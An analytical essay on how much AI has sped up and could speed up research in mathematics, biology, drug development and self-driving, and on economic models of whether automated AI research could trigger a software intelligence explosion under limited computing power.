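Long before AI, the time each test takes, *t*, was small in mathematics. A mathematician could often test a conjecture on a few examples in an afternoon, but finding an idea worth testing could take decades. If an idea takes a year to find and a day to test, a system that thinks a hundred times faster finishes each round in under five days instead of a year.

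The jump in mathematics is therefore what both sides should have expected from a system that thinks much better or faster than people. But it refutes the common intuition that a problem must need decades more work because brilliant people have already spent decades on it. Progress in a field can look slow because tests take a long time or because the thinking is hard, and it is easy to confuse the two from the outside. Some problems in biology may also mainly need a good idea, as Amodei suggests with the example of CRISPR.

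But the record contains little evidence about what happens when *t* is large. Calling the 2026 results "experiment made fast" is reasonable for the training, which probably involved an enormous number of scored attempts. It is less convincing for the discoveries themselves, unless every step a model considers and rejects counts as an experiment.

### Whether AI can choose the questions

Nearly all of these results answer questions that people had already asked. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes the new way of working, in which mathematicians find a published problem that a respected colleague thought worth writing down, give it to a model and wait an hour or two. Even listing such problems takes work. Erdős stated some of his ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, had to work out the most sensible version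 of each.

In October, Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, still treated an AI that picks out important questions as a future possibility. Models do choose smaller questions as they work, because they have to decide which intermediate results to prove, as with the new equation in the local smoothing proof. But the count of solved problems cannot show whether AI has become better at choosing important questions, because it covers only problems that people already cared about.

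This skill will probably improve more slowly, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem is interesting. Mathematicians often learn that only after years of seeing what the theorem leads to, so even in mathematics some feedback is slow and scarce.

Some mathematicians think that answers alone are not progress. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that a theorem becomes part of shared knowledge only after people have read, criticised and used it, and that large numbers of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires. This is a weak objection to the truth of the results, because Lean checks proofs whether or not anyone reads them, but a stronger objection to measuring progress by the number of problems solved. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities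 to build scientific understanding* itself describes the papers as "raw research data".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is more hopeful. In *The Mathocalypse*, he writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that people who understood the ideas in all 372 could do new things with them, some practical. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI.

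Understanding has sped up too, at least in places. Less than four weeks after the faster method's release, Shpilka (2026) explained it for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems. But in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) calls the guide a work in progress, and it still rests on thirteen statements it does not fully prove.

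At the recent rate, AI would solve the remaining 68 of the top 100 problems in about 13 months. It will probably take longer, since the remaining problems tend to be harder. Even so, mathematicians may soon need new questions faster than they have ever had to produce them. If mathematicians began choosing to work on conjectures that an AI had proposed, that would be good evidence that AI can help produce these questions.

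## Biology, medicine and driving, where checking is slow and costly

A computer can check a formal proof in minutes or hours, but biologists, doctors and the makers of self-driving cars have to wait for cells to grow, patients to respond and unusual events to happen on the road. If the speed of experiments limits progress, AI should have helped much less in these fields than in mathematics, except where someone had already collected the data or found a quicker test.

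### AlphaFold and the structures it learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists often measure the shape by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, which can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, often in minutes. A blind test in 2020 used proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 typically placed each protein's backbone within about one ångström of its measured position, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best program.

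AlphaFold 2 depended on an enormous amount of laboratory work, though few advances in biology look more like a large jump. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that researchers have filled since 1971. The archive's managers estimate that reproducing a typical structure would cost about $100,000, so reproducing the whole set would cost around $17 billion. The training itself took a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

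AlphaFold 2 also learned from evolution, by comparing each protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other. Positions that change together are therefore probably close together. Natural selection had already tested these mutations, so biologists could get the evidence by reading sequences instead of testing each mutation in the lab.

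DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for each structure in the training set. Divided among these predictions, the whole $17 billion comes to only about $85 each. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has described the work as a billion years of doctoral research done in one year. His figure amounts to five years per protein, though nobody would ever have measured most of them.

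Kelly is right that AlphaFold depended on data from past experiments, but it also made a great many new experiments unnecessary. Once researchers had measured enough proteins, AlphaFold could predict the structure of another in minutes. Researchers still need to check the predictions that matter most, and AlphaFold's confidence scores for each part of a structure help them choose which ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives these scores as one reason researchers value the program, and adds that nobody has yet produced an equivalent for more open-ended scientific reasoning.

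AlphaFold shows that 170,000 structures were enough, but a cleverer system might have needed fewer. Physicists know the laws that govern how a protein folds, so in principle a computer could calculate the shape without any measured structures. Detailed simulations of folding have worked mainly for small proteins that fold quickly, though a superintelligence might find a better way to do the calculation.

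Much of biology has no comparable archive. *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) gives the example of a white blood cell chasing bacteria. Researchers can make three or four of its proteins glow and watch them in the living cell, or they can kill the cell and take thousands of measurements at a single moment, but no instrument can do both. Plesa, who builds predictive models of how human cells age, concludes that some of the most important experiments are impossible at any budget.

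If Plesa is right, somebody has to invent the instrument before AI can do for living cells what it did for protein structures. Biology has advanced this way before. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that still predict nerve impulses, with the help of a new device that held a nerve cell's voltage steady while they measured the current. Inventing such a device takes ideas as well as tests, so AI could speed that up too.

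### Nearly eleven years for one drug

Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for lung scarring, shows how much time good predictions save when a drug must still be tested in patients. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found it. One program ranked possible target proteins by combining measurements from patients' tissue with the scientific literature. The researchers had tested this method by training it on old data and checking whether it predicted which targets drug companies later took up. The program ranked TNIK first, which nobody had studied as a target for this disease.

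A second program designed molecules to fit TNIK, whose shape crystallographers had already measured. The early molecules attached to it well, but liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they barely dissolved in water. The researchers had to revise the design and test the new molecule in mice and rats before giving it to 78 healthy volunteers. Insilico Medicine says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules in each drug programme, so the AI seems to keep the number of experiments low, though each programme still needs repeated experiments.

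On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in the large trial had received a dose. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. The company's own timetable, which Proffitt (2026) gives in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, has approval in September 2030. Together with the earlier dates, it gives roughly this history:

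| Stage | End of stage | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | mid-2021 | 18 months |
| Further safety work and the first small tests in people | mid-2022 | 12 months |
| Trial in 71 patients and preparation for the large trial | September 2026 | about 50 months |
| Enrolling about 320 patients | November 2028 (planned) | 26 months |
| Finishing treatment and analysing the results | December 2029 (planned) | 13 months |
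| Application and official review | September 2030 (planned) | 9 months |

AI mainly shortened the first stage. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico says the first stage usually takes two and a half to four years, while *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five. With AI it reportedly took 18 months, though *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that this figure comes from the industry. On these figures, AI saved between one and three and a half years out of a total of nearly eleven. Even if AI had done this stage instantly, approval would still not come before 2029.

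This seems to match Kelly's prediction, but the table only partly supports his reason for expecting delay, which was that living things take a fixed time to respond. The treatment periods in the two patient trials, 12 weeks and 52, add up to about 15 months, or 12% of the total. Most of the rest is the time it takes to arrange trials, recruit patients, analyse data and get permission.

Enrolment alone should take 26 months. About 50 hospitals are taking part, so each will enrol one patient every four months on average. If Insilico could recruit all 320 patients in six months, it would save 20 months, more than it would gain from an AI that designed drugs instantly. Recruiting that fast might be difficult because this kind of lung scarring is rare, but biology doesn't prevent it.

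### What sets the pace of trials

Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about clinical trial policy, thinks that trials and regulation will limit medicine more than ever once AI speeds up the earlier work. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) says that trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Trials also produce the patient data that would be needed to train better models, so slow trials hold back AI as well.

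Her main historical evidence is that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades, even though scientific tools improved enormously and let chemists make and screen far more molecules. A smarter AI could likewise fail to help if it only supplied more candidate drugs.

But Teslo notes that the decline has eased in the last decade, partly because genetic evidence has helped companies predict which drugs will work in people. Companies have also moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence. The use of genetic evidence is an example of better thinking making trials more productive. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs, although each would take as long as before.

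It is unclear whether AI has done this yet. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the trial results of AI-discovered molecules and found that 80 to 90% passed the first, small safety trials, well above the industry's usual rate. Only about 40% succeeded in the next stage, which tests whether a drug seems to work. That rate was normal, and the sample was small. The AI may therefore have been better at designing molecules that people can tolerate than at finding the right target.

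Teslo's other examples are about cost and regulation. Doctors saved an infant known as baby KJ with a gene-editing treatment made only for him. The scientists say they know how to do the same for other children, but manufacturing is too expensive, partly because of what regulators require. In about ten years, Chinese biotechnology companies' share of the licensing deals made by large Western drug companies has risen from almost none to more than half. Teslo treats this as evidence that faster trials are valuable. China also invested heavily and trained many scientists in that period, so faster trials can't be the only cause.

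Someone from an AI company told Teslo at a dinner that such obstacles wouldn't last, because AGI would soon be extremely persuasive. Persuasion might work against a pointless rule, but it would not work as well on a regulator who refuses to approve a drug because nobody knows whether it damages the liver, since persuading the regulator would not make the drug any safer.

Teslo's argument is therefore convincing about how long each drug takes, but less convincing about how many drugs AI could help produce. It also does little to support the "decades" version of the gradual view. If the main obstacles are recruitment, money and rules, governments could remove some of them in a few years, though their record so far isn't encouraging.

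### More ideas than laboratories can test

If AI speeds up thinking but not testing, untested ideas should accumulate. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by surveying 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

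In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall points out that the team behind these figures recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted too many frequent users of AI. They probably generate more ideas with AI than their colleagues, so the true share of scientists with a growing backlog could be lower. The answers are also the scientists' own impressions, and most of the authors work for Google, which sells AI.

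Later bottlenecks aren't always experiments. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that physical experiments or data collection held back nearly a quarter of respondents, and closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Nearly half of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work, and people in the health and life sciences spent the largest share.

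How much the backlog matters depends on how good its ideas are, which the survey didn't measure. If the ideas are mediocre, little would be lost by never testing them, even if the list grew longer. Codreanu told Gamble that the ideas seem worth considering.

Google DeepMind gives two encouraging examples from Co-Scientist, its system for proposing hypotheses. In one, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics, and had not published the answer. Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations in two days, with the correct one first. The team knew it was correct only because they had already done the experiments. Starting with the list might have saved them years, but they would still have had to test at least the first explanation.

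Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two candidate drugs for treating liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of his worked in tests on living human liver cells, but two of the system's did. If two of the five drugs work, three chosen at random would include both 30% of the time, so this result could easily be luck. Showing that AI picks better experiments would take many more such comparisons.

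In a much larger study with less favorable results, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers (Evans, 2026, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*). Reasoning models explored a wider range of ideas than older models. But none of the models spontaneously suggested that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more readily. This could waste a lot of laboratory time, because scientists who suspect there is no effect can often avoid a long search for its cause.

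The scientists also gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own, so the study measured their preferences, not whether the ideas were true. Silver and Sutton had warned about this weakness of human judges. Only a laboratory test can settle whether a high-ranked idea is better than a low-ranked one, and such a test would be fairly easy to run. A commenter on a post by the biologist Ran Blekhman suggests that laboratories include a few of the AI's low-ranked candidates in each experiment and compare how often they and the high-ranked ones work. If the high-ranked candidates don't work more often, the ranking isn't reducing the number of experiments needed.

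For now, scientists mostly use AI for work other than experiments. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Of the scientists who answered their survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But these scientists had signed up for a free-standing research plan from OpenAI, so they were probably more optimistic than most scientists.

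### Faster experiments

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why saving time on reading and ideas may change so little. If a task takes up a share *p* of a project and AI does it *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, an AI that does them a hundred times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.05. Blekhman lists what takes up the rest of a biologist's time, such as getting a grant, which takes 12 to 18 months, and breeding mice with the right genes, which takes many months.

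The formula assumes the project keeps the same steps, so it leaves out any gain from needing fewer experiments. Some of Blekhman's delays are also mainly office work. AI could help draft a contract between two universities or review a grant proposal, if the institutions let it.

Experiments can also get faster. Blekhman describes a company called Capable, which says its laboratory can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Ordinary laboratory work therefore had a lot of avoidable delay, which Capable removed mostly by reorganising. But a one-day test in mice can detect only effects that appear within a day, which rules out slow diseases such as lung scarring.

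Automated laboratories go further and let the AI choose the next experiment. In work that OpenAI announced in February 2026, its model GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, aiming to make a protein more cheaply with a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. The robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein appeared, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost of the protein fell 40%, from the previous best of $698 a gram to $422.

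GPT-5 set its first record after three rounds, which took two months. That is slow for software but very fast for biology, and it was possible because thousands of reactions could run side by side. If each reaction took an hour, running 36,000 of them one at a time would have taken about four years. GPT-5 still relied on experiment, and it ran far more reactions than a human team would normally attempt, in very few rounds. The result covers only one protein, and people still had to prepare materials and oversee the equipment.

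James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Robots that handle real materials raise safety problems that software doesn't, and the laboratories can be too expensive for most researchers. Larger and more complicated experiments are harder to simulate because data to train the simulations are scarce. Google DeepMind adds that automation can't make cell lines grow faster.

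Some laboratory skill is also hard to pass on in writing. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without help from AI models. Both groups could use the internet and attempted the same basic biology tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

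The advice may still have helped, because the trial had only nine successes in total and could have missed a considerable benefit. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference close to statistical significance. The models also date from the middle of 2025 and are now far out of date. Measuring how much AI helps in a laboratory takes months, and developers replace the models before the results appear. But the trial does show that a model's success on written biology questions was a poor guide to what a beginner could do with its advice.

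### Self-driving cars

Driving is a useful comparison with biology because tests don't have to wait for cells to grow. But mistakes can kill people, and the most important situations are rare. Google started its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By then its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

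Even a perfect car would need a long test to prove that it was safe. Suppose that fatal crashes happen at a rate *λ* per mile. The chance of driving *M* miles without one is *e*^(−*λM*). To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, a company needs this chance to be 5% or less for a car that is only as safe as people, so that a clean record is unlikely to be luck. This gives

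*M* = ln 20 / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, however intelligent they were. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but a company can't responsibly put thousands of cars on the road until it has some evidence that they are safe.

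Waymo got around part of this problem by counting types of crashes that are more common than fatal ones. Over 127 million miles up to September 2025, it reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Drug developers do something similar when they measure lung capacity instead of waiting to see how long patients live. These quicker measures are useful only if they predict the outcomes people care about.

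Simulation also gives Waymo's software much more practice per mile driven. Engineers can replay a real encounter and run thousands of variations without endangering anyone, for example by making another car pull out half a second earlier. In February 2026 the company described a system that generates whole scenes its cars have almost never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. But the engineers still needed real roads to find out what the simulation had left out, and even with five hundred simulated miles for every real one, the service did not arrive much before 2020.

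Driving may have needed less than eleven years of experiments, because Waymo was also waiting for better ideas and faster computers. Deep learning was barely in use when the project began. A teenager can learn to drive with about 50 hours of practice, or perhaps 1,500 miles, while Waymo's cars had driven more than ten thousand times as far before the public launch. Yudkowsky could fairly cite this as evidence that a better learner would need much less experience on the road. But teenagers have already had years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, and they still crash much more than older drivers.

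Waymo expanded faster after its first city. It needed eleven years to open in Phoenix, but by late February 2026 it was serving riders in ten American metropolitan areas and giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week. The slow part was getting a system safe enough to use at all. Most of what the cars had learned in one city evidently worked in the next, which is practical transfer within a single domain. This counts against the version of the gradual view in which each new place has to repeat the whole process.

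One bad test can also end a project. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, Waymo's main rival at the time, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work the following year.

### Which tasks in biology AI could speed up

In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) asks how much AI would speed up biology research if it stopped advancing quickly, because of regulation or because researchers ran out of improvements. Such systems would have roughly today's mix of abilities. They could be faster, more knowledgeable or trained on extra material such as robot simulations, but could not use a substantially new design. TsviBT separates the tasks that these systems might speed up by 10 or even 100 times from those they would speed up only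 a bit, such as novel experiment design and conceptual understanding.

This differs from the view of Blekhman and Teslo, who think AI will do the thinking well and then have to wait for the laboratory or the regulator. TsviBT thinks some of the thinking is itself among the things current AI speeds up least. Suppose half the work on a project is analysis, which AI does a hundred times faster, and the other half is devising new experiments, which it does only 1.2 times faster. Even if the tests themselves took no time, the project would finish only about 2.4 times faster.

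Skill in designing experiments would also let a laboratory run fewer of them. If TsviBT is right that today's kind of AI adds little to this skill, then AI's small effect on biology so far is weak evidence about what a much better designer of experiments could do. Amodei's tenfold speed-up assumes an AI that is better than the best biologists at this work, and no laboratory has had one.

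## Economic models of AI research with limited computing power

AI research is the deciding test of the claim that building AI has to be slow. AI systems could in principle do all of it on computers, but testing ideas uses expensive computing power that companies also need for training and running their products. If a vast increase in thinking can't speed up research much even in this field, the gradual view is probably right.

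Economists mostly approach this by asking whether better software alone, with computing hardware held fixed, could drive a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress, known as a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that might prevent one. Research has diminishing returns, experiments need computing power (and training needs data), some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes, such as training runs, take a long time whoever runs them.

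### How better software could speed up research

Most of the models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

*Ȧ* = *δ* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*).

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, usually taken as the work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and *Ȧ* is how fast *A* rises. *R* is research effort, and *δ* is a constant that converts effort into progress. The exponent *λ* describes how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. If it is lower, twice the effort gives less than twice the speed, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves.

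Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software:

*Ȧ*/*A* = *δ* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*).

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation gives

*Ȧ*/*A* = *δ* · *k*^*λ* · *A*^(*λ*−*β*).

If *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and if *λ* is smaller, it falls. Economists therefore look at whether the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above or below 1. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. At *r* = 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient, which supplies more than enough AI researchers for the next doubling of effort. At *r* = 0.5, it makes software only 1.4 times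 as efficient, which supplies too few.

Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled every eight months while effort doubled every ten, *r* would be 10/8, or 1.25.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The uncertainty is large, and language models are the only field whose whole 90% range, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies above 1. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure effort by the number of people publishing papers, even though people who improve language models often borrow ideas from other fields.

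Computing power grew quickly throughout the period these estimates cover, which probably makes *r* look too high. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods, such as the Transformer, help mainly in large training runs, so part of the progress attributed to them came from the extra chips. On the other hand, most estimates of *r* leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

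Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would be with these numbers if nothing else slowed it. Averaged over the three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

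This result depends on *λ* as well as *r*. A *λ* of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast, whereas economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps *λ* at 1 or below. Halving both *λ* and *β* leaves *r* the same, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17. It also requires software more than 100,000 times as efficient as today's, and there may not be that much room for improvement.

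### Adding the cost of experiments

So far the calculation has ignored experiments. To include them, economists make research effort depend on both research labour *L*, which can be human or AI, and experiment compute *K*. If the two matter equally at the start, a standard formula is

*R* = [½ · *K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + ½ · *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *σ* is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and a shop with ten left shoes and a thousand right ones can sell only ten pairs.

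Set *K* and *L* to 1, so that *R* is also 1, then let research labour grow without limit while the chips stay the same. If *σ* is below 1, the exponent (*σ*−1)/*σ* is negative, so the term with *L* in it shrinks to zero. What remains is

*R* = (½)^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)) = 2^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)).

This is the most that research effort can rise, however many AI researchers the company adds. The formula gives very different ceilings for values of *σ* that look close together:

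| *σ* | *R* with 10 times the labour | *R* with 1,000 times the labour | *R* with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

If *λ* is 1, AI progress speeds up by the same factor as *R*. A billion superintelligent researchers could then at most double the pace if *σ* is 0.5, but could in principle multiply it several hundred times if *σ* is 0.9.

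The first column of results shows why past data have not settled the matter. If a company increased its research staff tenfold, *R* would rise by a factor of 2.4 if *σ* were 0.7 and 2.9 if it were 0.9, and existing data are not good enough to distinguish the two. Automation would increase the research workforce much more. Chan and colleagues estimate that it could supply millions of AI researchers, based on the roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate a day. An AI uses about half a million tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day, which gives 20 million researchers.

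A ceiling on *R* also means that an explosion cannot last, though a high ceiling leaves room for a very large burst of progress first. Once research effort stops rising, the growth rate is a constant times *A*^(−*β*), which falls as the software improves. Progress could keep accelerating only if *β* were negative, meaning ideas got easier to find, and in that case people could have caused an explosion without AI.

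### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the only direct estimate of *σ* for AI research, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and compared each company's research computing per employee with the prices of computing and labor.

Suppose the price of butter falls and a baker starts spending a larger share of the budget on it. The baker is probably using butter in place of something else. If the price rises and the share still goes up, the baker probably can't do without it. Whitfill and Wu apply the same reasoning through the equation

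ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* · ln(*w*/*p*) + constant,

where *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of computing power. The more strongly companies respond when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, the higher *σ* must be.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing was 2.58, which means one can easily replace the other. As computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it.

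They then changed one assumption and counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, rather than its raw computing power. A company with 1,000 units of computing power can run ten experiments of 100 units each. If its computing power grows tenfold but a useful experiment also has to be ten times as large, it can still run only ten. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and companies had still spent a larger share on them. The new estimate of *σ* was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of the left and right shoes.

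The same data therefore suggest either that AI researchers could largely do without extra computing power or that they would be useless without it. Whitfill and Wu give reasons to distrust both estimates. They had only 27 yearly observations and no direct record of how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses raw computing power. If that were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should have made little difference, but it changed the result completely.

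The disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they don't, better software also relieves the shortage of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then rise together, *R* rises in proportion to *A* whatever *σ* is, and the dividing line goes back to *r* = 1. If experiments do have to grow, this relief disappears because, as Chan and colleagues point out, more efficient software makes the largest training runs more powerful by the same proportion, so a company can run no more experiments of the relevant size than before.

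Past research points both ways, since small models revealed the Transformer's advantage but misled researchers about how much text to use in training.

### Why figures from factories may not apply

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, researchers at Epoch AI pointed out that *σ* is about 0.7 between workers and equipment in American manufacturing. They argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would die out before software became even ten times as efficient.

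Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of *σ* in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speed-up in AI progress to between 2 and 100 times. Davidson finds a limit below 10 times implausible. With unlimited talent, a company could stop failing experiments early, design better ones, remove waste from every program it uses, and run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

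Davidson also doubts that the estimates apply to an explosion, which would change the ratio of workers to equipment by a factor of many thousands. Economists typically measure *σ* where that ratio varies by about a factor of two. They often look only a year or so ahead, before firms have time to reorganise, and longer studies find values closer to 1. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Eight AI researchers in a survey that Davidson cites guessed that AI progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

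These are good reasons not to apply the 0.7 figure from factories to AI. They give weaker support for any particular higher number, because Davidson's sense of what is implausible comes largely from conversations with AI researchers, who have never worked with unlimited colleagues.

Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world can now run far fewer experiments near the size of its largest models. If such experiments were essential, progress in methods should have slowed, and Davidson says it hasn't. But a leading company's budget has grown much faster than the world's supply, so such a company may be running about as many large experiments as it ever did. The number of researchers has also grown, which would have hidden some of any slowdown.

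A thought experiment provides another objection to a low *σ*. Suppose a company has the same staff as OpenAI, but its only computing equipment is a man with an abacus. The formula treats labour and computing power alike, so if *σ* is 0.7 and the two start with equal weights, replacing the abacus with every AI chip in the world would make the company's research only five times as productive, which is absurd. A low *σ* also fits poorly with history. The computing power available for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-million-fold since 2012, while research labour has grown perhaps a few thousand times. If neither could replace the other, one of them should have become almost worthless, yet companies still pay enormous sums for both.

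Someone who believes in a low *σ* can answer that equal weights make sense only for a company that would benefit about equally from more researchers or more computing power. The company with the abacus badly needs computers and would gain nothing from another researcher. This answers the abacus example better than it answers the history. The best answer to the history is again to count large experiments instead of raw computing power, because their number has not grown a hundred-million-fold and may not have grown at all. So the objection is strong against a low *σ* for computing power in general, but much weaker if experiments have to keep up with the largest models.

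Davidson guesses that *σ* lies between about 0.83 and 1. At those values, computing power would hardly limit progress until research labour had grown enormously. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone would match the effect of 100,000 times as much training compute within a year.

### Estimates of whether progress would run away

Computing power matters even at *σ* = 1, where it sets no ceiling. Suppose it accounts for a share *s* of research, so that *R* = *K*^*s* · *L*^(1−*s*). If *K* is fixed, doubling the labour *L* multiplies *R* by only 2^(1−*s*), so (1 − *s*) · *r* has to exceed 1, rather than *r* alone.

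Ho and Whitfill put the share at about two thirds, based on how AI companies divide their research spending between chips and people. That cuts their estimates of *r* from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, which moves all of them below the threshold of 1. They also estimated *r* from the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget instead of from published papers. Their inputs give about 0.95 before the correction and 0.3 after it.

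Even if the figure is below 1, automation could make progress several times faster when AI first takes over the research. The pace could then gradually slow down again, but several years' worth of progress might happen in the meantime.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models this initial jump. A company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much research labour and the same chips. Davidson and Houlden guess that software progress would at first be about eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. As in Yudkowsky's guess about faster researchers, limited computing power and other constraints would prevent nearly all of the extra labour from speeding up progress.

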